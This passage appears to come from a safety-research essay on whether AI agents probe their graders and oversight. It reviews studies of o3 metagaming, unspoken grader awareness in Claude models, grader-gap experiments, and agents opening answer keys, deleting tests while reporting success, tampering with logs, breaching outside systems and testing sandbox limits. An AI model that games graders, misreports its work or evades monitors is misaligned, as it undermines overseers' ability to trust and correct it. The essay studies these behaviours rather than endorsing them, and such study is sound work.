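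Huang and colleagues also tested finished models, which developers had trained in many different ways, so we cannot tell from the scores whether rewarding information gain makes a model more likely to trade some safety for information. Giving the same model the multiple-choice questions before and after information-gain training would be an inexpensive first test.

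## Reasoning about graders that grew during ordinary reinforcement learning

A model can start thinking about its grader without any reward for gathering information. OpenAI and Anthropic have both seen this in their own training runs, and neither is known to have used an information-gain reward in them. These runs are therefore relevant to premise 2 and to the indirect half of premise 3, where knowing about the grader helps the model score higher. Most of the evidence is about what models think about graders, with much less on what they do to learn about them.

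### How o3 came to think about oversight

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which examines AI models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied metagaming during one stage in the training of o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This stage was meant only to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They used Apollo's tests to compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

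On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the model's reasoning mentioned being in such a test in 2% of samples early in the training stage and 20.6% at the end, even though the training included no alignment tests. On difficult engineering tasks, the figure stayed at zero, so the model had not begun to suspect an alignment test everywhere. But metagaming in the broader sense, which includes reasoning about any feedback or oversight outside the scenario, grew on both kinds of task.

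When researchers asked the model to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, it did not improve significantly over the same period. Training probably made the model more likely to think about oversight, but not much better at judging when oversight was present.

Longer reasoning might also explain the growth, since a model that writes more will mention more things. The researchers checked this in a test called Log Falsification, where the model has to record values that exceed a permitted limit and might falsify them instead. The share of samples with metagaming rose steadily, while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed about the same.

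The words the model used for oversight changed too. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly referred to things outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only by reading many samples by hand. On five of the tests, the model wrote "Redwood", apparently after the safety organization Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". Searching for the word "grader" would have missed many of these cases.

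The model increasingly searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there, which is the finding closest to the claim. Successful cheating probably does not explain the increase, since the researchers saw very little of it in the training environments over the same period. An agent may also look for a grader to settle what an unclear task requires, as in the January 31 invoice case.

### Awareness that grew only when it was useful

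One of Apollo's tests gives the model a reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. The prompt says that the model is in an evaluation, and the model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold blocks deployment instead.

Evaluation awareness, under all of the many definitions the researchers tried, rose significantly during training in the version that rewards doing badly and did not rise in the other. This makes sense, because when good answers both satisfy the testers and keep the model in use, working out what the testers intend would not change what the model should do.

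However, the prompt had already told the model that it was in an evaluation. Over training, the model reasoned more about what the evaluation meant, which is different from discovering that an evaluation was taking place. An agent could become much more interested in the purpose of a test without opening any more files.

More reasoning about oversight also did not consistently make behavior better or worse. In another test, the model fills in a private survey that helps decide what powers it will get, and then has to give a copy to a safety board. Over the training stage, the model considered more and more ways someone might check its answers, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

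### Before and after alignment training

OpenAI later gave o3 alignment training, and the effect varied greatly between tests. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where the agent may falsely claim to have finished an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the sandbagging test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

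Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model can get through alignment training by revising its beliefs about what the training rewards. Suppose the billing agent is penalized for claiming to have fixed a bug when it hasn't. It could learn to be honest, or learn that this grader checks such claims. Either lesson would raise its score, but the second would leave it with just as much reason to think about graders.

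Metagaming is much rarer in real use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and use different units, so they are weak evidence of which product has more metagaming. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment.

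The low rates are evidence against the idea that training on graders leaves a model preoccupied with them everywhere. They are weaker evidence about agents that work alone for long periods, because those agents may have more to discover and more reason to look.

### Following a hint against instructions

The model often identified an alignment test correctly and then chose the misaligned action anyway. This conflicted with the researchers' initial assumption that it was trying to work out whether each scenario was real. They therefore built the setting described in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, where the question of what is real hardly arises. The prompt includes an instruction about which number to give and a separate field that contradicts it by hinting that odd numbers earn reward.

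A checkpoint from late in the training stage followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the finished o3, across several wordings of the instruction. The model increasingly followed fields labeled "score" or "grade" over training, but it ignored the hint when the researchers labeled the field as a cost or a loss, so it was responding to the idea of a reward, not just to conspicuous text.

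Warnings reduced the behavior but did not stop it. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, then said more and more bluntly that they did not want it to do so. The late checkpoint still followed the hint in some samples. It also did so when the prompt gave an audit rate that made discovery almost certain, and when the prompt promised that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation. In some samples, the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that the promised review was a bluff.

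These experiments mostly test how a model uses information about its reward, because the hint is already in the prompt. One variation comes closer to probing. The researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and then followed it. The model was evidently willing to work for a fact about its reward, although it might have decoded a strange string of code on any subject.

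Commenters on the article disagree about the late checkpoint's goals. One argues that only a model that cares about reward on the current task would take such obvious bait, because a model with long-term plans would avoid revealing that it cheats. The reply is that the model had not yet been trained to seem aligned, so it had little reason to hide its cheating. A model with long-term plans might also have picked up a habit of chasing reward because doing so had worked so well in training.

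The disagreement matters for probing because a model that optimizes only for its current score can ignore a monitor that never affects that score, while a model with long-term plans would have reason to learn about the monitor as well.

### Grader awareness that never reaches the page

A model can also think about its grader without writing about it. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report published with that model in April 2026, describes two such cases from training and calls them rare. In one, the task was to edit something without macros or scripts. The model used macros anyway and added an unused variable called No_macro_used, set to "True".

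Nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader. But Anthropic used a tool to turn the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, into short text descriptions. When the model defined the variable, the descriptions referred to signaling to "potential checkers".

In the other case, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had broken and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens. This prompt included an explanation of how the model would earn most of its reward, so the model did not have to infer that a grader existed. Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken reasoning affected the model's behavior in either case.

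By June, Anthropic was describing unspoken grader awareness as prevalent in some of its coding environments. The detailed analysis in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 used a somewhat different version of the model from the one Anthropic released. For each episode, the researchers selected 50 random tokens from the model's text and translated the activations at each one into words. A judge model picked out the descriptions that mentioned grading. Another model then read these alongside the transcript and decided whether the episode showed unspoken grader awareness.

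It also distinguished nominal awareness, in which the model only registers that a grader exists, from exploitative awareness, in which the model considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Nominal awareness was more common.

Translations of activations can be wrong, so the researchers checked them with a simpler method. They recorded the model's activations on the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and on similar prompts that added that the code would be graded. The difference between the two gives a direction that should represent being graded. Activations from the episodes the first method had flagged lay closer to this direction than activations from other episodes. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features, but found nothing. Anthropic suspects the concept is too complex for the available features.

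Anthropic divides its coding environments by how likely a model is to exploit graders that are AI models. Both types of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Awareness also grew during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness grew more than exploitative awareness.

This pattern suggests that the model was responding to what its graders rewarded. When the grader is another model, presentation can sway the score, so thinking about the grader can help a model score higher. Presentation has less effect when the grader is a program that only runs tests.

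### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

To test whether the awareness affected behavior, Anthropic's researchers weakened the direction that represents being graded while the model worked in high-risk environments. They measured how often the model described minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, and announced that it was following the user's instructions. All three became less common, and the model earned less reward for its behavior. Its solutions to the coding problems stayed largely the same.

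Grader awareness therefore affected the model's behavior, but mostly its style. Anthropic found no serious increase in misaligned behavior when it suppressed the awareness, and does not see the results as a cause for concern about the model's alignment. It has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness teaches a model to exploit loopholes more generally. It suggests testing this by strengthening the direction and checking whether the model exploits more loopholes.

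The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company. When the researchers rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common, but awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the training prompts must therefore also have encouraged the habits.

This evidence concerns whether models believe a grader exists, not whether they try to find out. A model that is already sure there is a grader could even probe less, since it would gain little by confirming it.

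According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, as measured from activations. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Claude Fable 5.2 knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned that an honest answer would earn less.

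Awareness of being tested also seems to affect more choices in newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness affected a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These transcripts come from behavioral tests, so the rate may be much lower in ordinary coding work.

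### Planting opposite beliefs about the grader

Thinking about a grader is one thing and acting on the thought is another. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore define reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader prefers. Their method, which trains two copies of a model on documents with opposite claims about the grader, yields a single number:

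grader gap = rate of a behavior if the grader prefers it − rate of the same behavior if the grader prefers the opposite

The documents also say that another authority has the opposite preference, because otherwise the result would be ambiguous. A model that read only that graders like list comprehensions might write more of them because it assumed users like them too, or just because the documents mentioned them.

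The researchers checked the method on models whose preferences they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its grader gap averaged 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model, built on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, which matched Redwood Research's impression of how thoroughly it had learned to cheat.

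The effect on honesty was large in o3. The table shows how often two checkpoints from the capabilities training broke their promise not to use a restricted tool.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary test holds those beliefs fixed, so it would probably not reveal this.

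Models also acted on these beliefs more often than they mentioned them. In tests for reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%.

However, the trend varied in strength between tests, and all the checkpoints came from a single training run.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Its training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Either way, ordinary reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward.

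### Why varied training might favor thinking about the grader

The essay *Physics of RL* gives a mathematical model of when reward-seeking should win out. It divides attempts at a task into two kinds. In one, the agent reasons about how it will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. In the other, it relies on local skills suited to the environment, such as knowing where date errors usually occur in billing code.

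Suppose the billing agent makes 1,000 attempts and reasons about the grader in 50 of them. Thinking about what the tests are likely to cover helps it, so it succeeds in 60% of those 50 attempts, compared with 40% of the other 950. That makes 30 successes with grader reasoning and 380 without. If training made the agent imitate its successful attempts, the share of attempts that include grader reasoning would rise from 5% to about 7% (30 of 410).

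In each further round, the odds of grader reasoning would be multiplied by 60/40, or 1.5. After eight rounds, more than half of the attempts would include it. The essay compares this process to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population:

growth in p ∝ p × (1 − p) × (success with grader reasoning − success without it)

Here p is the share of attempts that include reasoning about the grader. Growth is slow when p is close to zero, because training has few such attempts to reinforce.

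But local skills also improve, and at first they get most of the practice. If the agent's local success rate reached 60% after three rounds, grader reasoning would lose its advantage and stall at about 15% of attempts. So in a single environment, the outcome depends on the size of the initial advantage and on how quickly each approach improves, which the essay calls its learnability.

Adding environments can favor grader reasoning over local skills, because grader reasoning may transfer better. Knowing where date errors tend to occur barely helps with searching medical records, but asking what the grader will check may help in both tasks. Suppose that practice in one environment improves grader reasoning in every other environment by 2% as much as in its own, and local skills by 0.1% as much. With 101 environments, grader reasoning improves three times as fast as it would with one, while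 local skills improve 1.1 times as fast.

The essay concludes that sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. In its simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting share of reward-seeking raises the number of environments needed by roughly the same factor.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The conclusion mainly assumes that reasoning about the grader gives agents an advantage in skill on average, and that this reasoning transfers between environments at least as well as local skills do. The advantage also requires that the agent is clever enough to work out what earns reward, that what earns reward can be worked out, and that time spent on the question isn't heavily penalized.

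The essay describes several of its simplifications as unrealistic. Real attempts do not divide neatly into two kinds. The model also treats the two sets of skills as separate, although an agent that reasons about its grader still needs local skills to do the work. According to the essay, reward-seeking would probably win more easily if local skills also improved the attempts with grader reasoning.

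Readers also objected that many general skills have nothing to do with reward. Arithmetic, for example, transfers well too. This objection seems to me more serious than any of the others.

So does the habit of working out what a user really wants, which developers would be glad to encourage. Varied training should favor that habit over skills tied to one environment, for the same reason that it favors grader reasoning. The model compares grader reasoning only with such skills, so it does not predict which general habit training would favor.

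Another reader asked whether reasoning about the grader is worth the effort. If it works only when the agent also has the skill a particular task requires, training may do better to improve that skill and skip the extra thought. But one general habit could be easier to learn than many separate skills.

Researchers have begun to test the selection process itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) followed three internal features of a model during reinforcement learning on school math problems. A feature's correlation with reward at the start was associated with whether it later became stronger or weaker. The paper analyzes such changes with the Price equation, another tool from evolutionary biology:

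change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward + change during transmission

In the billing example, the covariance is 0.0095 and the average reward is 0.41, which gives the same rise of about 2 percentage points.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually replace guesses about how far grader reasoning transfers. The prediction about varied training is still a hypothesis.

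### Training that hides the reasoning

Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalizing an agent for reasoning about its grader may teach it to avoid detection instead of giving up the reasoning. Alignment training nearly eliminated visible metagaming in Log Falsification, but they cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing its reasons down.

Penalties for cheating carry a similar risk. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper's alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the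 monitors missed. It is unknown whether the method would work on reasoning about graders.

The rates at which models mention graders in their visible reasoning probably understate how often they reason about them. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5, a monitor that read only the visible reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than were flagged from translations of the model's activations. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

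Probing is harder to hide than thinking, because opening a file leaves a command in the log. But without the agent's written reasoning, an observer may not be able to tell probing from ordinary work.

### What an information-gain reward might add

OpenAI's and Anthropic's results indicate that a model can reason about graders, and even search for one, without an information-gain reward. Nobody has measured whether adding such a reward would increase either behavior. The *Physics of RL* model suggests that it could increase or decrease them.

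In the billing example, a narrow reward for locating bugs would mostly improve local skills. If this reward raised the success rate from 40% to 55% for attempts without grader reasoning, and from 60% to 65% for attempts with it, the odds of grader reasoning would grow by a factor of 1.18 per round instead of 1.5. A broad reward that also rewarded finding facts about the grader would make those odds grow faster. If it added 0.2 to the average reward of attempts with grader reasoning and nothing to the others, the factor would rise to 2.

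Researchers could compare otherwise identical agents with and without the extra reward, measuring their searches for a grader, their grader gaps and their unspoken grader awareness. The searches would be the most direct evidence of probing, because an agent that studied its grader out of curiosity and then ignored what it found would still be probing, even though its grader gap would be zero.

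## Agents that open test files, answer keys and environment code

Developers and outside testers have caught AI agents opening answer keys, searching for grading scripts and trying to extract hidden tests, mostly without being told to. In most of the published cases, the agent was probably looking for the answer to its task, but an agent could do the same things to probe its training or oversight, as the claim predicts.

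### Four reasons to open a file

The agent fixing the invoice bug might open a file to understand the codebase, find the answer, learn the scoring rule, or find out who is monitoring it.

| What the agent is after | Example in the billing repository | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Its bearings | Reads the test folder before editing anything | It opens many ordinary files as well, then works on the bug |
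| The answer | Opens the developers' own fix | It copies or matches the fix and stops investigating |
| The scoring rule | Opens the scoring script to see which due date earns the point | It shapes its work to fit the checks |
| Who is watching | Opens the logging configuration | The task doesn't need the file, and the agent's reasoning or later behavior refers to the monitor |

Looking for scoring rules or monitors counts as probing because they are part of oversight, but looking for the answer does not, even if the answer is in the grader's folder.

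To classify a real case, an observer needs to know what the agent opened, whether the task required it, what the agent did next, and what its written reasoning or activations showed. Some cases remain unclear even then, because a test file often shows both what the code should do and how the grader will check it, and occasionally contains the whole solution.

### Planted tests and solutions

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured how often agents open test files and reference solutions. They added a folder to each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. The folder held the task's reference solution and the tests that would score the agent's work. A readme in the folder explained what these files were for but did not forbid reading them. A program recorded every time an agent opened one.

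When the prompt contained no warning, five models opened the planted files in 158 of 438 runs (36%). The rate ranged from 22.7% for Kimi K3 to 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent opened the solution in 110 of these runs and only the tests in the other 48. An agent looking only for the answer would presumably have opened the solution too, so in some of those 48 runs the agent was probably exploring its environment or checking how its work would be scored.

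These counts do not show whether an agent opened a file to get oriented or for one of the other purposes. A command that searches the text of every file in the working folder would open the planted files even if the agent did not know they were there. In runs with a general warning against unintended solutions, half of the first openings came in the first quarter of the run, when any programmer would be looking around.

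Kimi K3 wrote "JACKPOT!" on finding a reference solution and planned to check its own work against it. Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained a full reference solution, which let it match details it would otherwise have guessed. It disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. Both agents used the files for the answer, and neither showed any interest in who was monitoring them.

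Instructions greatly reduced how often four of the models opened planted files. The general warning lowered the rate to between 11.8% and 25.0%, and telling them not to open solution or test files lowered it to between 0% and 3.4%. These models' tendency to open the files is therefore weak enough that a plain instruction nearly eliminates it. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened planted files in 59.8% of runs after the general warning, up from 47.7%, though the difference may be due to chance. It still opened them in 16.3% of runs when the prompt told it not to read the folder.

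The same method could measure interest in oversight. Researchers would add one file describing who monitors the session and another containing nothing useful, then count how often agents open each. If agents opened both equally often, they would probably just be reading everything.

### Looking for the answer

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the records of its past tests for cheating and published the results in late 2025. One of these tests, Cybench, uses puzzles from old hacking competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Many competitors had posted their solutions online. GPT-5 used such posts to solve puzzles in three instances, and the older o3 did so in one.

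In two of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 looked up a newer version of the code and read how someone else had fixed the bug. Claude Opus 4 read later changes in some repositories' Git history (the record of every change to the code), but CAISI found no case where it read the official fix. The successful cases are easy to classify because the agents opened material that contained the answer and then used it.

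Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model guessed at flags by combining words from the puzzle, which never worked. Several also edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini most often, but the scoring system restored those files before grading. An agent that guesses a flag is not gathering information. The agents that edited the tests evidently didn't know how the scoring worked, which would be surprising if they had a strong habit of studying the grader.

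The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, found frequent attempts in its own tests of hacking skill. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by a shortcut. None of the prompts asked for cheating, but every model tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

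| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The true cheating rates may be higher, because AISI's automated monitor could have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a lot.

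These rates also count behavior other than probing, such as searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems that were not the target. Some agents examined the evaluation software, but they did so to see whether it would leak the solution. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, so no agent could solve it. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert. When an agent cannot succeed through honest work, anything it might learn about its environment becomes relatively more valuable.

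In July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. The models had inferred that the company might hold the test's solutions. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Their method was more extreme than in the earlier cases, but they were again trying to get the answers.

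### Answers found by identifying the test

Claude Opus 4.6 was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a short AI-generated incident summary, the model detected that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key.

Anthropic reports in the changelog of that model's system card that an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version of BrowseComp. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The correction lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. "Unintended solutions" is a broad label, so the model did not necessarily identify the test in all 11 cases.

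The model learned which test it was taking, which is a fact about its oversight, so this case is more relevant to the claim than an ordinary search for leaked answers. But knowing it was in BrowseComp helped the model mainly because it led to the answer key. Curiosity about oversight would be a better explanation if the model had gone on to find out who was running the test or who would read the transcript.

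Claude Mythos 5 also used a leaked answer on a coding task that its written reasoning identified as graded. Anthropic reports that the repository's Git history contained the finished reference solution. The task didn't forbid consulting the history, and programmers routinely do so. In its reasoning, the model acknowledged the reference and decided to match it, giving as one reason that the resulting name was "reasonably concise". Its final report mentioned neither the reference nor the Git history.

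Anthropic also translated the model's activations into text. Where the model justified its choice, the translations described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. The model was therefore probably using the reference both to get the answer and to guess what the grader would accept. It appears to have assumed that a grader existed, and it did not open anything to check.

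Anthropic found the same behavior in training when it reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts. The model sometimes recovered reference solutions from Git history and other leftover files. If those attempts scored well, training would have strengthened the habit of looking for such files, which supports the indirect half of premise 3. Anthropic found no clear cases of deceptive or highly surprising behavior that wasn't at least roughly aimed at solving the task.

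### Looking for the scoring rule

The clearest example of unprompted probing comes from the OpenAI model that reasoned more about graders as capabilities training went on. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes a late checkpoint that searched its repository for files such as "grader.py" and for the function that would score its submission. He says it did this "quite regularly" but gives no rate.

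Searching for a particular file name is better evidence of purpose than opening a file. An agent that lists a folder may find a scoring script by accident, but this model must have been looking for a grader from the start. It had probably learned that such files often exist, either from text about machine learning or from its own training environments. The searches meet the definition of probing because they were aimed at finding out how the work would be scored.

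METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, saw something similar in GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model probed for the scoring rule by using its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it searched for the expected answer and gained access to hidden source code that contained it. Unlike the billing agent, GPT-5.6 Sol could submit, learn something about the tests, and use what it learned on the same task.

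METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR estimates how long a task, measured in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. For Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Cheating therefore helped a lot on long tasks, where an agent has the most to gain from knowing what the tests check.

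In the ExploitGym incident, the agents went after the answer first and then the scoring. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research found. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the test. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. They needed to know what the scorer would accept, so learning about the scorer was a practical step toward a higher score.

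*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often exploiting a grader involves reading it. It collects 331 tasks from public benchmarks in which an agent can pass the checks without doing the work as intended. The researchers found these tasks by telling three models to look for such shortcuts, so the results show only what the models can do when asked.

Of the 3,632 successful exploits, 529 (about 15%) involved reading the checking code or an answer key. A much more common exploit, found in 2,243 runs, was a solution that passed the tests but contained no real logic. An agent can often guess what a weak test will accept, just as the billing agent could return the one date mentioned in the bug report. Even agents with a strong motive to beat a grader may therefore have little need to study it.

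The models also responded differently to the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of 2,462 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 2,163. Gemini 3.1 Pro also opened planted files more often than any other model in the experiment by Roth and colleagues.

### Looking for who is watching

Cases about monitoring or deployment are much rarer. The nearest unprompted one is in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5. The model sometimes tested the boundaries of its sandbox (the closed environment that limits what an agent can reach) and of related security systems, in ways "not strictly relevant to the task at hand". Of the behaviors in these reports, this looks the most like curiosity. But testing a boundary is different from probing a monitor, and the model may have been checking what it could use later in the task. Anthropic describes the behavior as occasional and as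 a form of overeager work on the user's goal.

Agents can find out who is evaluating them when told to investigate. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why it was there. The agent identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name, and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research. The researchers closed gaps after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the information. Nobody has reported an agent putting comparable effort into this without being told to.

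In another case, a faulty setup started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder to work on math problems, and they shut down one another's programs. Some wrongly concluded, without checking, that a filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words, so they changed their vocabulary.

The table sorts all eleven cases by their most likely purpose.

| Case | What the agents opened or looked for | Most likely purpose |
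|---|---|---|
| Planted files, Roth and colleagues | Reference solutions and tests | Orientation or the answer |
| Past tests, CAISI | Online solutions and newer code | The answer |
| Hacking tests, AISI | Online solutions, evaluation software and other systems | The answer |
| ExploitGym, OpenAI and Greenblatt | Solutions, then what the scorer would accept | The answer, then the scoring rule |
| BrowseComp, Anthropic and OECD | The test's identity and its answer key | The answer |
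| Git history, Anthropic | The reference solution | The answer, with the grader in mind |
| "grader.py", Hobbhahn | The grading script | The scoring rule |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Hidden tests and expected answers | The scoring rule and the answer |
| *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich and colleagues | Checking code and answer keys | The scoring rule or the answer |
| Sandbox boundaries, Anthropic | Limits of the sandbox and security systems | Unclear |
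| OpenClaw, AISI | Who was running it and why | Who was watching, as instructed |

Three of the eleven cases involve facts about testing, containment or deployment: BrowseComp, the sandbox boundaries and OpenClaw. The logs in the ExploitGym incident might be a fourth. In BrowseComp and ExploitGym, the facts helped the agents get a better result, and OpenClaw was following instructions. The sandbox boundaries are therefore the only case in which an agent might have been looking into oversight for no further purpose.

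Agents in the experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues used the reviewer file to check whether someone was watching. This is still the clearest example of such checking, although the researchers had prepared the agents to use the file.

### Why the purpose is hard to read

Sorting these cases by purpose depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which is often missing. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

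Bercovich and colleagues had a language model rate how suspicious each transcript was, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The model caught 82% of the exploits when it could read the full transcript, including the agent's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the commands and their results. An agent's curiosity about a monitor should be even harder to detect.

Searching an agent's reasoning for telltale words can also mislead. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) scanned 1,680 test runs for terms such as "evaluator", "supervisor" and "monitoring". Most matches referred to parts of the task, such as a program that evaluates ledger reports. The clear signs of evaluation awareness came mostly from Gemini Pro, usually when it refused or completed the task safely. In the billing repository, an agent that writes "check the monitor" may just be fixing the monitoring code.

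Translated activations help when the written reasoning gives no relevant information, as in the Git-history case. But Anthropic warns that they show which concepts the model associates with its situation, not whether it is acting on those concepts.

### Is this the predicted probing?

On one reading, these agents already probe their training and oversight, as the claim predicts. The checkpoint Hobbhahn describes looked for its grader, and GPT-5.6 Sol experimented to learn about hidden tests, both without being told to. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares such agents to malicious software that examines its surroundings and behaves harmlessly when it detects that it is being analyzed. It recommends treating any probing of the environment as a sign of risk.

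On this reading, an agent that doesn't initially care about oversight may still learn how evaluators work, because it looks for answers where they keep their files. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench flag that someone had accidentally left in a task's configuration file. A configuration file can also show how a test is scored or which commands are logged. If training rewards agents for searching such files, they may regularly learn facts about oversight without looking for them.

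On the other reading, the agents are pursuing a good result and look wherever they might find one. Roth and colleagues found that agents opened planted files more often on harder tasks, where finding a solution helps more. Harder tasks also take longer, which gives agents more chances to open the files, but general curiosity about the environment would not obviously depend on difficulty. The agents' other tactics, guessing flags and writing hollow solutions, also fit this reading because they can raise a score without the agent learning anything.

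Good programmers also read the tests, and developers usually give a coding agent access to them so that it can check its work. A rule that treated every opened test file as a warning sign would often flag honest agents. The comparison with malicious software is also loose, because such software examines its surroundings to decide how to behave, while most of these agents used what they found to finish the task.

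The second reading explains more of the cases. It is a weaker explanation for the searches for "grader.py" and the attempts to extract hidden tests, where agents were looking for information about oversight. But that information can raise an agent's score, so an outcome reward could be enough to explain why agents look for it. The evidence therefore supports the view that agents probe when it helps them, with little sign that they habitually probe for its own sake.

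No model in these cases is known to have been trained with an information-gain reward, but that is weak evidence that none was, because companies publish little about how they train their best models. Anthropic, for example, describes the training of Mythos 5 only in outline. Either way, these cases cannot show whether such a reward makes probing more common. If the reward is for information about the correct answer, an agent would also earn it by opening an answer key, as happened in the billing repository. The reward could therefore make agents better at finding leaked answers without making them more interested in who is watching them.

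## How much an agent's own probing adds to its situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, and its ability to use that knowledge. Under Premise 5, probing adds to this awareness. How much it adds depends on what the agent could have learned in other ways. For example, opening a file about oversight matters less if the agent already knew what was in it.

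### Two kinds of knowledge and five sources

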